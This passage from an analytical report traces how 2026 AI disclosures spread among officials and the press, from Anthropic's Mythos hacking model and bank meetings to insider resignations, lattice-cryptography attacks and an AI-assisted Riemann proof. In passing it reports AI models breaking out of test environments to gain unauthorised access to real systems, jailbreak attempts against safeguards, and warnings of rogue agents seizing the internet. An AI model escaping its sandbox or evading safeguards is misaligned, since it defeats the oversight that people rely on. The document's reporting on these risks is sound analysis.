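- 7 April: Anthropic announced the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, met the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other large banks.
- 9 April: Bloomberg reported the meeting, which had been private.
- 10 April: The Bank of Canada met a group that includes the country's six largest banks and its banking regulator, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the American meeting on Fox News.
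- Mid-April: Britain's AI Security Institute published independent test results, while security researchers argued about how new the danger was.
- 13–17 April: Officials discussed Mythos at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Finance chiefs of the G7 countries talked about an international framework for overseeing AI, as The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) reported.
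- 16 April: OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced that it was sharing a model specialised for cybersecurity with vetted organisations, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).
- 22 April: A British group that includes the Bank of England and major banks declared the sector "prepared", Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported.
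- 29 April: Canada's banking regulator emailed banks and insurers a warning that named Mythos.

The message changed as it spread, much as messages did in the laboratory chains. Bloomberg wrote that officials wanted banks to know about "possible future risks" from Mythos and similar models. By the next morning, Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026) reported concern that the model "posed a critical threat to the finance industry". Many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting, which makes the summons look less dramatic, but Semafor's short version leaves this out.

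Hassett also changed the story by telling Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". In Anthropic's announcement, the decision was the company's own and depended on safeguards rather than officials' approval. A viewer who heard only Hassett would have thought the government had examined the model and insisted on the delay.

News outlets summarized the British test results in opposite ways. The institute had found continued improvement over earlier models on isolated hacking exercises and "significant improvement" on attacks that require many steps. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* reported, roughly correctly, that the model stood out at combining steps into complete intrusions. A summary in Tom Quinn's article for the site Digit described Mythos as powerful on isolated tasks but struggling more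 with complex attacks. Quinn had some basis for doubt, since the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, but the summary presented an area of significant improvement as a weakness.

### What made the signal stronger

Anthropic's refusal to release the model probably did more than any test score to make the announcement memorable, because anyone can understand a company declining to sell its best product, while few people can judge a claim about software flaws. The sacrifice was visible but only partial, since Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members once their free use ran out.

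The involvement of well-known companies gave the news further weight. Apple, Google and Microsoft are competitors, so their decision to join the same project suggested that their engineers had seen something that justified working together. The banks at the Treasury meeting were all systemically important, meaning that regulators think their failure could endanger the wider financial system.

Powell's presence may have mattered most. The Next Web pointed out that the Fed chair normally keeps some distance from the Treasury, and people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that his attendance showed the concern was about the whole financial system. They also took it as a sign that the meeting was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were in court. The government was acting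 on Anthropic's warning despite distrusting the company, which made the warning harder to dismiss as a favour to a friendly company.

The link to banks came partly from how Anthropic happened to describe its findings. Bloomberg noted that none of the company's examples concerned financial institutions specifically. But in describing a flaw in web browsers, Anthropic's security team had written that a hacker's site could read data from another site, such as "the victim's bank". The Next Web repeated those words in its report on the British meetings. Together with the Treasury meeting, they let readers of a story about browsers and operating systems picture a specific danger, that a stranger could look into their bank account.

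The Star reported that the apparent urgency of the Treasury meeting helped put officials and bankers outside the United States on high alert. Many had no access to the model and knew little except that the Americans were worried. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, imagined waking up to find that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that in the wrong hands the technology "could be really bad".

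The Canadian and British authorities knew about the American meeting before they held theirs. The meetings in Washington, Ottawa and London were therefore not fully independent judgements that the danger was serious, though they looked that way to newspaper readers. A person familiar with the Canadian discussions said they were a chance to share information and did not concern any active or imminent threat. A week later, bne IntelliNews covered the officials' discussions under the headline *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026).

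### What made it weaker

The most persistent suspicion was that the warning was an advertisement. The Next Web reported that the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the episode "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and complained that many journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, said on a podcast that Anthropic was good at "scaring people" when it launched products. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted an expert who thought it "smells overhyped" and objected that nobody outside could evaluate the model. People inclined to believe Anthropic therefore took the secrecy as a sign of danger, while others took it as a sales technique.

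Bankers who had access to Mythos often sounded calmer than officials who didn't. Ted Pick, head of Morgan Stanley, said "AI is our friend". Robin Vince, head of BNY, called the model an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology", according to S&P Global (2026). JPMorgan's finance chief placed it on a continuum the bank had long dealt with. They may have tested the model and found it manageable, but bank executives also have good reason not to sound frightened in front of investors. However, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, said the model showed "a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed".

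Mythos competed for attention with an energy shock caused by a war in the Middle East, and the two fullest reports from the IMF meetings differ on which was the main subject. The Star, carrying Bloomberg's report, wrote that the war dominated the talks and Mythos added "a layer of dread". The Irish Times, carrying the *Financial Times*, reported that Mythos dominated and was all that many people wanted to talk about. The reporters may have spoken to different people, but the difference is a reason not to measure officials' alarm from press accounts.

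Technical language and the lack of victims probably also reduced public attention, though nobody has measured by how much. Anthropic's main examples were flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel. Billions of people depend on such software, but few know what it does. Anthropic had also repaired or reported the flaws before anyone was known to have exploited them, so news programmes had no harm to show, such as emptied bank accounts or closed hospitals.

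### Was the alarm justified?

The alarm can be read as warranted and useful. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, argued that governments should treat the model, and the speed at which such abilities were improving, as a national-security risk requiring urgent action. On this view, the early warning gave software makers time they wouldn't otherwise have had. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the collapse in the time needed to find flaws "challenging" but also a chance to fix many of the internet's hidden bugs.

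The independent tests support much of this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network. Capturing it requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

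On a sceptical reading, Anthropic presented ordinary progress as a sudden emergency. The security firm AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. No catastrophe followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which seemed about as capable on some tests.

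Epoch AI's review of June 2026 explains much of this dispute by separating the skill of finding a flaw from that of building an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. The seven-month jump it measured was mainly in building exploits. GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of the trend. It had seemed equal to Mythos Preview partly because some tests were too easy to tell the strongest models apart.

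The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 organisations, records of the more serious kinds of flaw were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use from Anthropic alone, so the rise does not prove a leap in capability. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The browser maker Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite human researchers, but the model found no entirely new types of flaw there. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

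The sceptics therefore seem largely right about finding flaws but wrong about exploiting them, a distinction Schneier himself acknowledged. Models were already good at finding flaws, so the skill an attacker still lacked was exploitation, where the evidence for a jump is strongest. This favours the view that the alarm was warranted, at least among people responsible for important computer systems. The tests didn't examine whether any bank was about to lose its customers' money, so they don't support that claim.

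On the earlier trend, comparable models would have been due around November 2026, only seven months later, so Vince could reasonably call the development predictable and regulators could reasonably call it sudden. Zvi Mowshowitz took a middle position in *Claude Mythos #3*. He argued that the model fitted the trend after allowing for its size and the time elapsed, but that the ability to build larger models again was itself a break. Even steady progress can cross a dangerous threshold suddenly, and by his account cyber abilities had crossed one at which they became frightening.

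Some people who had helped spread the alarm remained unsure whether it was justified. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had published an explanatory video within days of the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he gave a 50% chance that they had been.

### Banks and their regulators

Banks responded mainly by speeding up work they already knew they should do. Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to repair software faster, check their suppliers, restrict access to their systems and get better at detecting intruders, and conceded that none of this was new. ING, the largest Dutch bank, told S&P Global that it was shortening the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. Sergio Ermotti, head of the Swiss bank UBS, said the problem would need "a lot of investments and resources".

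These are statements of intent, and S&P Global gives no total for what banks spent. Some of the strongest calls for banks to modernise came from firms that sell them technology. The disclosure probably affected spending, since many banks described similar plans, but the size of the effect is unknown. The effect was also uneven. A source told S&P Global that banks in the euro area still had no access to the model as of 8 May, so they were preparing for an attack by a tool that their American competitors could test.

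Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, said after the meeting of 10 April that it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines, but it issued a bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), before the end of the month. In it, OSFI described AI as transforming the threat environment and questioned whether existing ways of managing repairs were fast enough. The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* described OSFI's email of 29 April as notable because regulators rarely name a product.

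British authorities still issued warnings after the reassurance of 22 April. In May, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, the financial regulator, jointly warned that current models could already exceed a skilled human's hacking ability at greater speed and lower cost. In a letter published by the Bank of England, Bailey cited Anthropic's count of 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May, which still needed checking, and said he expected the capability to spread to models that anyone can download. In July, the Bank was still telling firms to act in its stability report, according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026).

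The large institutions that declared the sector prepared may have been right about themselves. But as a signal of risk, their declaration fit poorly with the emergency meetings before it and the stronger warning that followed within weeks. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that Parliament's Treasury Committee had meanwhile criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under a regime for critical suppliers by the end of 2026.

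### The White House changes its mind, partly

The Trump administration had generally opposed new rules for AI, but by early May it was considering oversight of advanced models. Fortune (2026) attributed the change to Mythos and wider fears about hacking and misuse. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The next day Hassett suggested that companies might have to prove their models safe "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported.

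Much of this was gone within a month. The testing centre had to take its announcement down shortly after posting it, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order because he feared it would harm American competitiveness. The order he signed on 2 June asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the earlier draft. It expressly ruled out using its provisions to create a licensing system.

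Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks helped secure the shorter period and the ban on licensing. He had weakened the risk signal in April by treating it as a sales technique, and in May he helped weaken the response. Bessent's influence had the opposite effect. The order told his department to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from CSIS, a Washington research centre, linked the department's role to Bessent's early dealings with the companies and raised the concern that agencies with more expertise would only be consulted.

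CSIS concluded that the order stemmed from Mythos but would probably change little, because most major developers already let the government test their models. That is a fair judgement of the order, but the administration took a much harsher step ten days later.

### A public version after nine weeks

On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and send them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that requests were rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

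Both sides of the April dispute could cite the release in their favour. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly the company had gone from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version, and a sceptic could reasonably ask how grave the danger had been. But Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models once it had better safeguards, so the sale didn't contradict the warning. Its outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all the safeguards, without finding one. But the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, so it remained unclear whether nine weeks was long enough.

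On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that the flaws found this way were minor and that rival models could find them too. The company was making much the same complaint about the government that critics had made about Anthropic in April, that it exaggerated what a model could do.

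The order lasted less than three weeks. Officials allowed selected American organisations back on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Union, which had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, had received an offer in early June and lost it within days. Chatham House argued that such reversals confuse markets and make it harder for countries to prepare together. The episode suggests that the April disclosure had changed what officials were willing to do, even though the order of 2 June had changed little on paper. A year earlier, officials would probably not have forced a popular product off the market over a report of one limited jailbreak.

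By October the arrangement had become routine. Anthropic had moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

### Did officials react more than the public?

Officials and executives almost certainly reacted more than the general public. In April alone, they held meetings in at least three countries, put the model on the IMF's and G7's agendas, and began new supervisory work. In the Annenberg survey, neither attention to AI nor concern about it rose between spring and summer.

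The comparison is limited because it sets what officials did against what the public told pollsters, and the polls may have missed a short burst of worry in April. Much of the official response also required little commitment. Holding a meeting does not bind anyone to a rule, and the first formal American measure was voluntary.

Still, the order of events supports the same conclusion. The Treasury received the warning before most newspapers did, and regulators acted on private briefings rather than on pressure from voters. Regulators could also act on the warning by checking that banks had repaired their software, whereas a customer who read about Mythos could do little beyond installing updates and hoping that the bank was doing the same.

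The statistical model of Burns and colleagues would suggest a different pattern. Given rough guesses about a similar invented announcement, it predicted a worried public and unremarkable news coverage. The mismatch may be partly because the students in its data all read a description of the event, while many Americans probably never read about Mythos. The model also doesn't account for a company warning a finance minister directly, and in April 2026 the first important meeting took place before much news coverage or public response.

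## Insider warnings and cryptography results in autumn 2026

Probably the most widely seen AI warning of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, and of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He did not report any test or name a new ability.

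Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His estimate was a personal judgement covering the years to about 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" meant about 2030. It also concerned future systems; he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

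As the story spread, two details changed in ways that made the warning sound weightier. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but other outlets gave the figure as views, and one person can account for several. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) described Coxon as a former safety researcher, although he had worked on pretraining.

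### Why this resignation spread further than earlier ones

Other insiders had already resigned with much the same message. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million. Coxon's first post had 169 million by 13 September, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Several of the earlier critics were more senior than Coxon, so neither rank nor the argument can explain the difference.

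One likely reason is that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's models had got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, suggests that this gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue, and that worries about data centres and jobs had made them readier to listen. Coxon did not announce a capability jump, but his readers could connect his warning to one they had recently heard about.

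Coxon also had support from two colleagues at Anthropic, the researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". In the 1988 list of events with high signal value, a resignation in conscience suggests that managers are hiding a risk. That partly fits what Coxon described, because he wrote that executives were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press. But once current staff openly agreed with him, the message became that the people in charge believed the danger was real and were carrying on anyway, which is harder for a company to deny than a cover-up.

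Publicity also helped. According to paddo, *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. Forlini reports that Coxon began a media tour the same day. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

The best comparison for Coxon is Sharma, who left the same company seven months earlier. The disclosure of Mythos Preview, the escapes from test environments and most of an election campaign came between the two resignations. Only Coxon had immediate support from colleagues and a major newspaper ready to publish. Paddo thinks the colleagues made the difference. That is plausible, but Hubinger replied so soon that his effect on the view counts can't be separated from that of the original post. Luck may also have mattered, as it did in the triclosan simulations.

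Critics attacked both the warning and its coverage. Forlini objected that Coxon gave no documents, no examples of negligence and nothing for the public or regulators to do. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused the press of repeating doomsday talk with little connection to reality. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else. There is less reason to suspect marketing here than there was with Mythos Preview, because Coxon was leaving the industry and gave up his equity. Forlini's objection is harder to answer, because nobody can check a belief about the future the way they can check a software flaw.

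Wide attention also didn't mean a lasting rise in concern, which was at about the same level in Quinnipiac's September poll as in March.

### How the companies and Congress responded

Anthropic first replied that it would keep testing its models for dangerous abilities and wanted to discuss the pace of releases with the rest of the industry, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (IT之家, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* began its summary with the most alarming part of his essay, a warning that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, possibly within six months.

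Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo points out, they agreed about the danger but not about how to respond to it. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting the training of models.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the company was willing to slow its research. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that he also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns.

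Both companies had held similar positions before September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a slowdown or suspension in early June and that Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary slowdown in late July. At about the same time as Altman's comments, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had petitioned the US government to help slow development. The resignation probably explains the timing of the September statements more than their content.

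Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. Among Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs a committee that oversees government AI safety researchers, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

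Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but he had started work on it before Coxon resigned. The Republican leaders, who decided what reached a vote, showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the election, and its Speaker planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind the same legislation, which a decade of hearings had failed to do. Solender's account suggests a more modest effect, because the warning made many politicians speak but their proposals were scattered and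 the leaders were unmoved.

### October's warnings, the FTC and the midterms

On 3 October David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he found AI companies not "nearly careful enough" and wanted them to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. His criticism was more specific than Coxon's. He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), relaying the essay through TechCrunch, adds that he cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its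 safety measures.

Robinson's warning also reached people who don't follow technology. LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) covered it for a mass-market entertainment audience. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), on the website of a San Diego radio station, added that OpenAI had delayed a model over safety concerns. A week after the essay, Simon (2026) interviewed him on national public radio in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. There is no view count to compare with Coxon's. The House was in recess before the election, so its members had less opportunity to respond with hearings or bills.

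On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further and urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). A resignation attracts attention, but much of the force of September's warning came from people who still worked at Anthropic. If such people follow Bengio's advice, the next person to resign may have fewer colleagues inside to confirm what they say, though former employees may feel freer to speak.

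The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents. The agency was reportedly interested in safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The investigation began in the summer, so the escapes from test environments are a likelier cause than Coxon. The September warnings may have encouraged the agency to press harder, but there is no evidence that they did.

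The warnings seem to have had limited influence on the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. All three were already issues before September, and none is about extinction. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's did badly. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the elections, if President Trump will sign it. The warnings may therefore matter most in 2027, when the members who promised to act will control the agenda.

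### A weakness in encryption

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by unreleased Claude models on lattice cryptography, a method of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in the hundreds of dimensions used here. Two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems like this. Their lattices have extra regularities, which keep the keys short but might also help an attacker.

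One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some kinds of lattice system. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on these regular grids in "quasi-polynomial" time. For a problem of size n = 1,024, an exponential method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰⁸ of them. A quasi-polynomial method might take n^(log₂ n) steps, or about 10³⁰, while a polynomial method that takes n³ steps needs about 10⁹. A quasi-polynomial attack is startling in theory because designers hope that an attacker's work will grow exponentially, but it can still be useless in practice.

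The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers, published its assessment of the results as the news broke. It had discussed them at an invitation-only meeting at MIT in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to quantum-resistant cryptography problems* (2026). The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack did not break either standard, predicted that the attack would improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant encryption. An MIT cryptographer said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", as Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reported the same day. On 3 December NIST, which issues the standards, announced that it had assessed the results and remained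 confident in the standards.

Many headlines kept the reassurance. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), written for security professionals, added in the rest of its headline that the research was "not a reason to worry". The Record's headline, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), included the experts' verdict alongside the frightening phrase. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* called the weakness theoretical but also recalled that a cryptic link had caused fears days earlier. Fike's (2026) headline for Vice's general readers, *Anthropic Used Claude to Discover a New Cryptographic Attack Method*, had no such qualification. None of these headlines mentioned the three papers that supported lattice security.

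These few headlines, though not a proper sample, contrast with the triclosan chains, in which reassuring statements disappeared fastest. Reporters who wrote the story on the first day could already include the experts' opinion. After the announcement of Mythos Preview, by comparison, people argued for days before the first independent test results came out.

### A second warning in the same week

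That week American officials also urged organisations to change their encryption faster. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the officials were responding to discoveries about cryptography now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work. Officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they did not publish the details, so outsiders couldn't judge how serious the discoveries were.

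Anthropic's attack concerned the new, quantum-resistant encryption, while the unpublished discoveries concerned the older kind that the new one is meant to replace. A reader who saw only the headlines could have thought that officials wanted everyone to hurry towards a system that an AI had just shown to be weak. In *Anthropic's Lattice Findings: No Panic, But Migrate Now*, Chowdhary (2026) summarised both stories in one sentence and reported that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies had joined the National Security Agency in calling for a fast move to the new encryption.

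The confusion may do little harm to organisations that follow the advice, since both the panel and the officials recommended moving to the new encryption. It would do harm if managers who were reluctant to pay for the change used Anthropic's result as a reason to wait.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, ten days before the lattice papers, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The result was a larger surprise than the lattice papers, but it threatened nobody. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis the most important unsolved problem in their field, and it carries a prize of $1 million.

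The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Independent checks were again quick. On the first day, Yates (2026) wrote "Huge news, if true" in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* and explained that experts still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was really the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Some coverage stayed cautious for longer than it needed to. Around 23 November,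 TechSpot's headline was still *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*.

The proof drew public attention. Sexton (2026) covered it on the first day for a conservative American politics site, in *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help*. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) brought it to a large general audience, and The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) described excitement and resignation among mathematicians. In Cambridge, the mathematician Jack Thorne's talk on the proof "nearly burst the lecture theatre", according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

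This story also seems to have changed as it spread. Alpöge described guiding the search from a simpler problem and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By 30 November, The Korea Daily had published an article in which a high-school dropout solved the problem by typing three words into Claude. That version is much easier to retell, but it is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's account.

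Other mathematical results that autumn may have had a narrower audience. In October OpenAI published AI-generated methods for multiplying whole numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), called the two big open problems in her field. Aaronson and Huiberts are specialists, and neither result is as famous or as easy to put in a headline as the Riemann hypothesis.

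No official emergency meeting about the Riemann proof is publicly known, which is unsurprising because there was no victim to protect, no company to blame and nothing for a regulator to order. Although the proof endangered nothing itself, it arguably had high signal value. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements, including in reasoning, and the lattice attack was itself mathematical, so an official who wanted early notice of what AI might do to encryption could have learned something from the proof.

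### Comparing the cases

| | Insider warnings | Lattice papers | Unpublished discoveries | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Departing and serving staff | The company, with outside reviewers | Security officials, joined by technology companies | An Anthropic mathematician |
| Concreteness of harm | Extinction, with no detailed account of how | A weakness in theory, with no practical attack | A threat to encryption now in use, details secret | None |
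| Dispute | Intense | Little so far | Hard to have without the details | Brief caution before the checks |
| Expert assessment | Personal estimates | A panel at once, NIST after three days | Not public | Two Lean organisations the next day |
| Available action | New laws; little for individuals | Continue changing encryption | Change encryption faster | None needed |
| Official response | Many proposals in Congress, no quick law | A statement of confidence | An urgent call to act | None publicly known |

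These cases show that a disclosure can cause a political stir without announcing a new capability, as Coxon's did. They also show that a huge capability jump can draw no visible official response in its first two weeks, even when the public hears about it.

We can't tell from these cases which row of the table matters most, because they differ in almost every row. The review panel may have helped keep the reception of the lattice papers calm, but the attack was also impractical, so reporters might have been just as calm without a panel. A practical attack assessed just as promptly would be a better test. The unpublished discoveries suggest that officials can act firmly without public evidence when they have a clear remedy to recommend, but that is only one case, and most of the facts are secret.

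By 5 December the lattice papers had been public for only five days, too short a time for polls, new rules or much outside research. The panel expects the attack to improve. If it improves a great deal, people may remember "not a reason to worry" much as residents near Three Mile Island remembered the first day's assurance that everything was under control.

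## How governments respond to a hazard or a race

When news of a capability jump arrives, a government may restrict the technology if officials see it as a hazard, or spend money to build the same thing sooner if they see a rival taking the lead. Both responses are amplification in the framework's sense, so a ban and a crash programme could score the same on a measure of how strongly a government reacted. Governments can also do both at once, for example by denying a technology to a rival while hurrying to develop it themselves.

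### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The satellite was a harmless 84-kilogram metal ball with a radio transmitter inside. The launch had signal value because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Sputnik 2, launched a month later, weighed 508 kilograms and carried a dog, which made the rocket's power more obvious.

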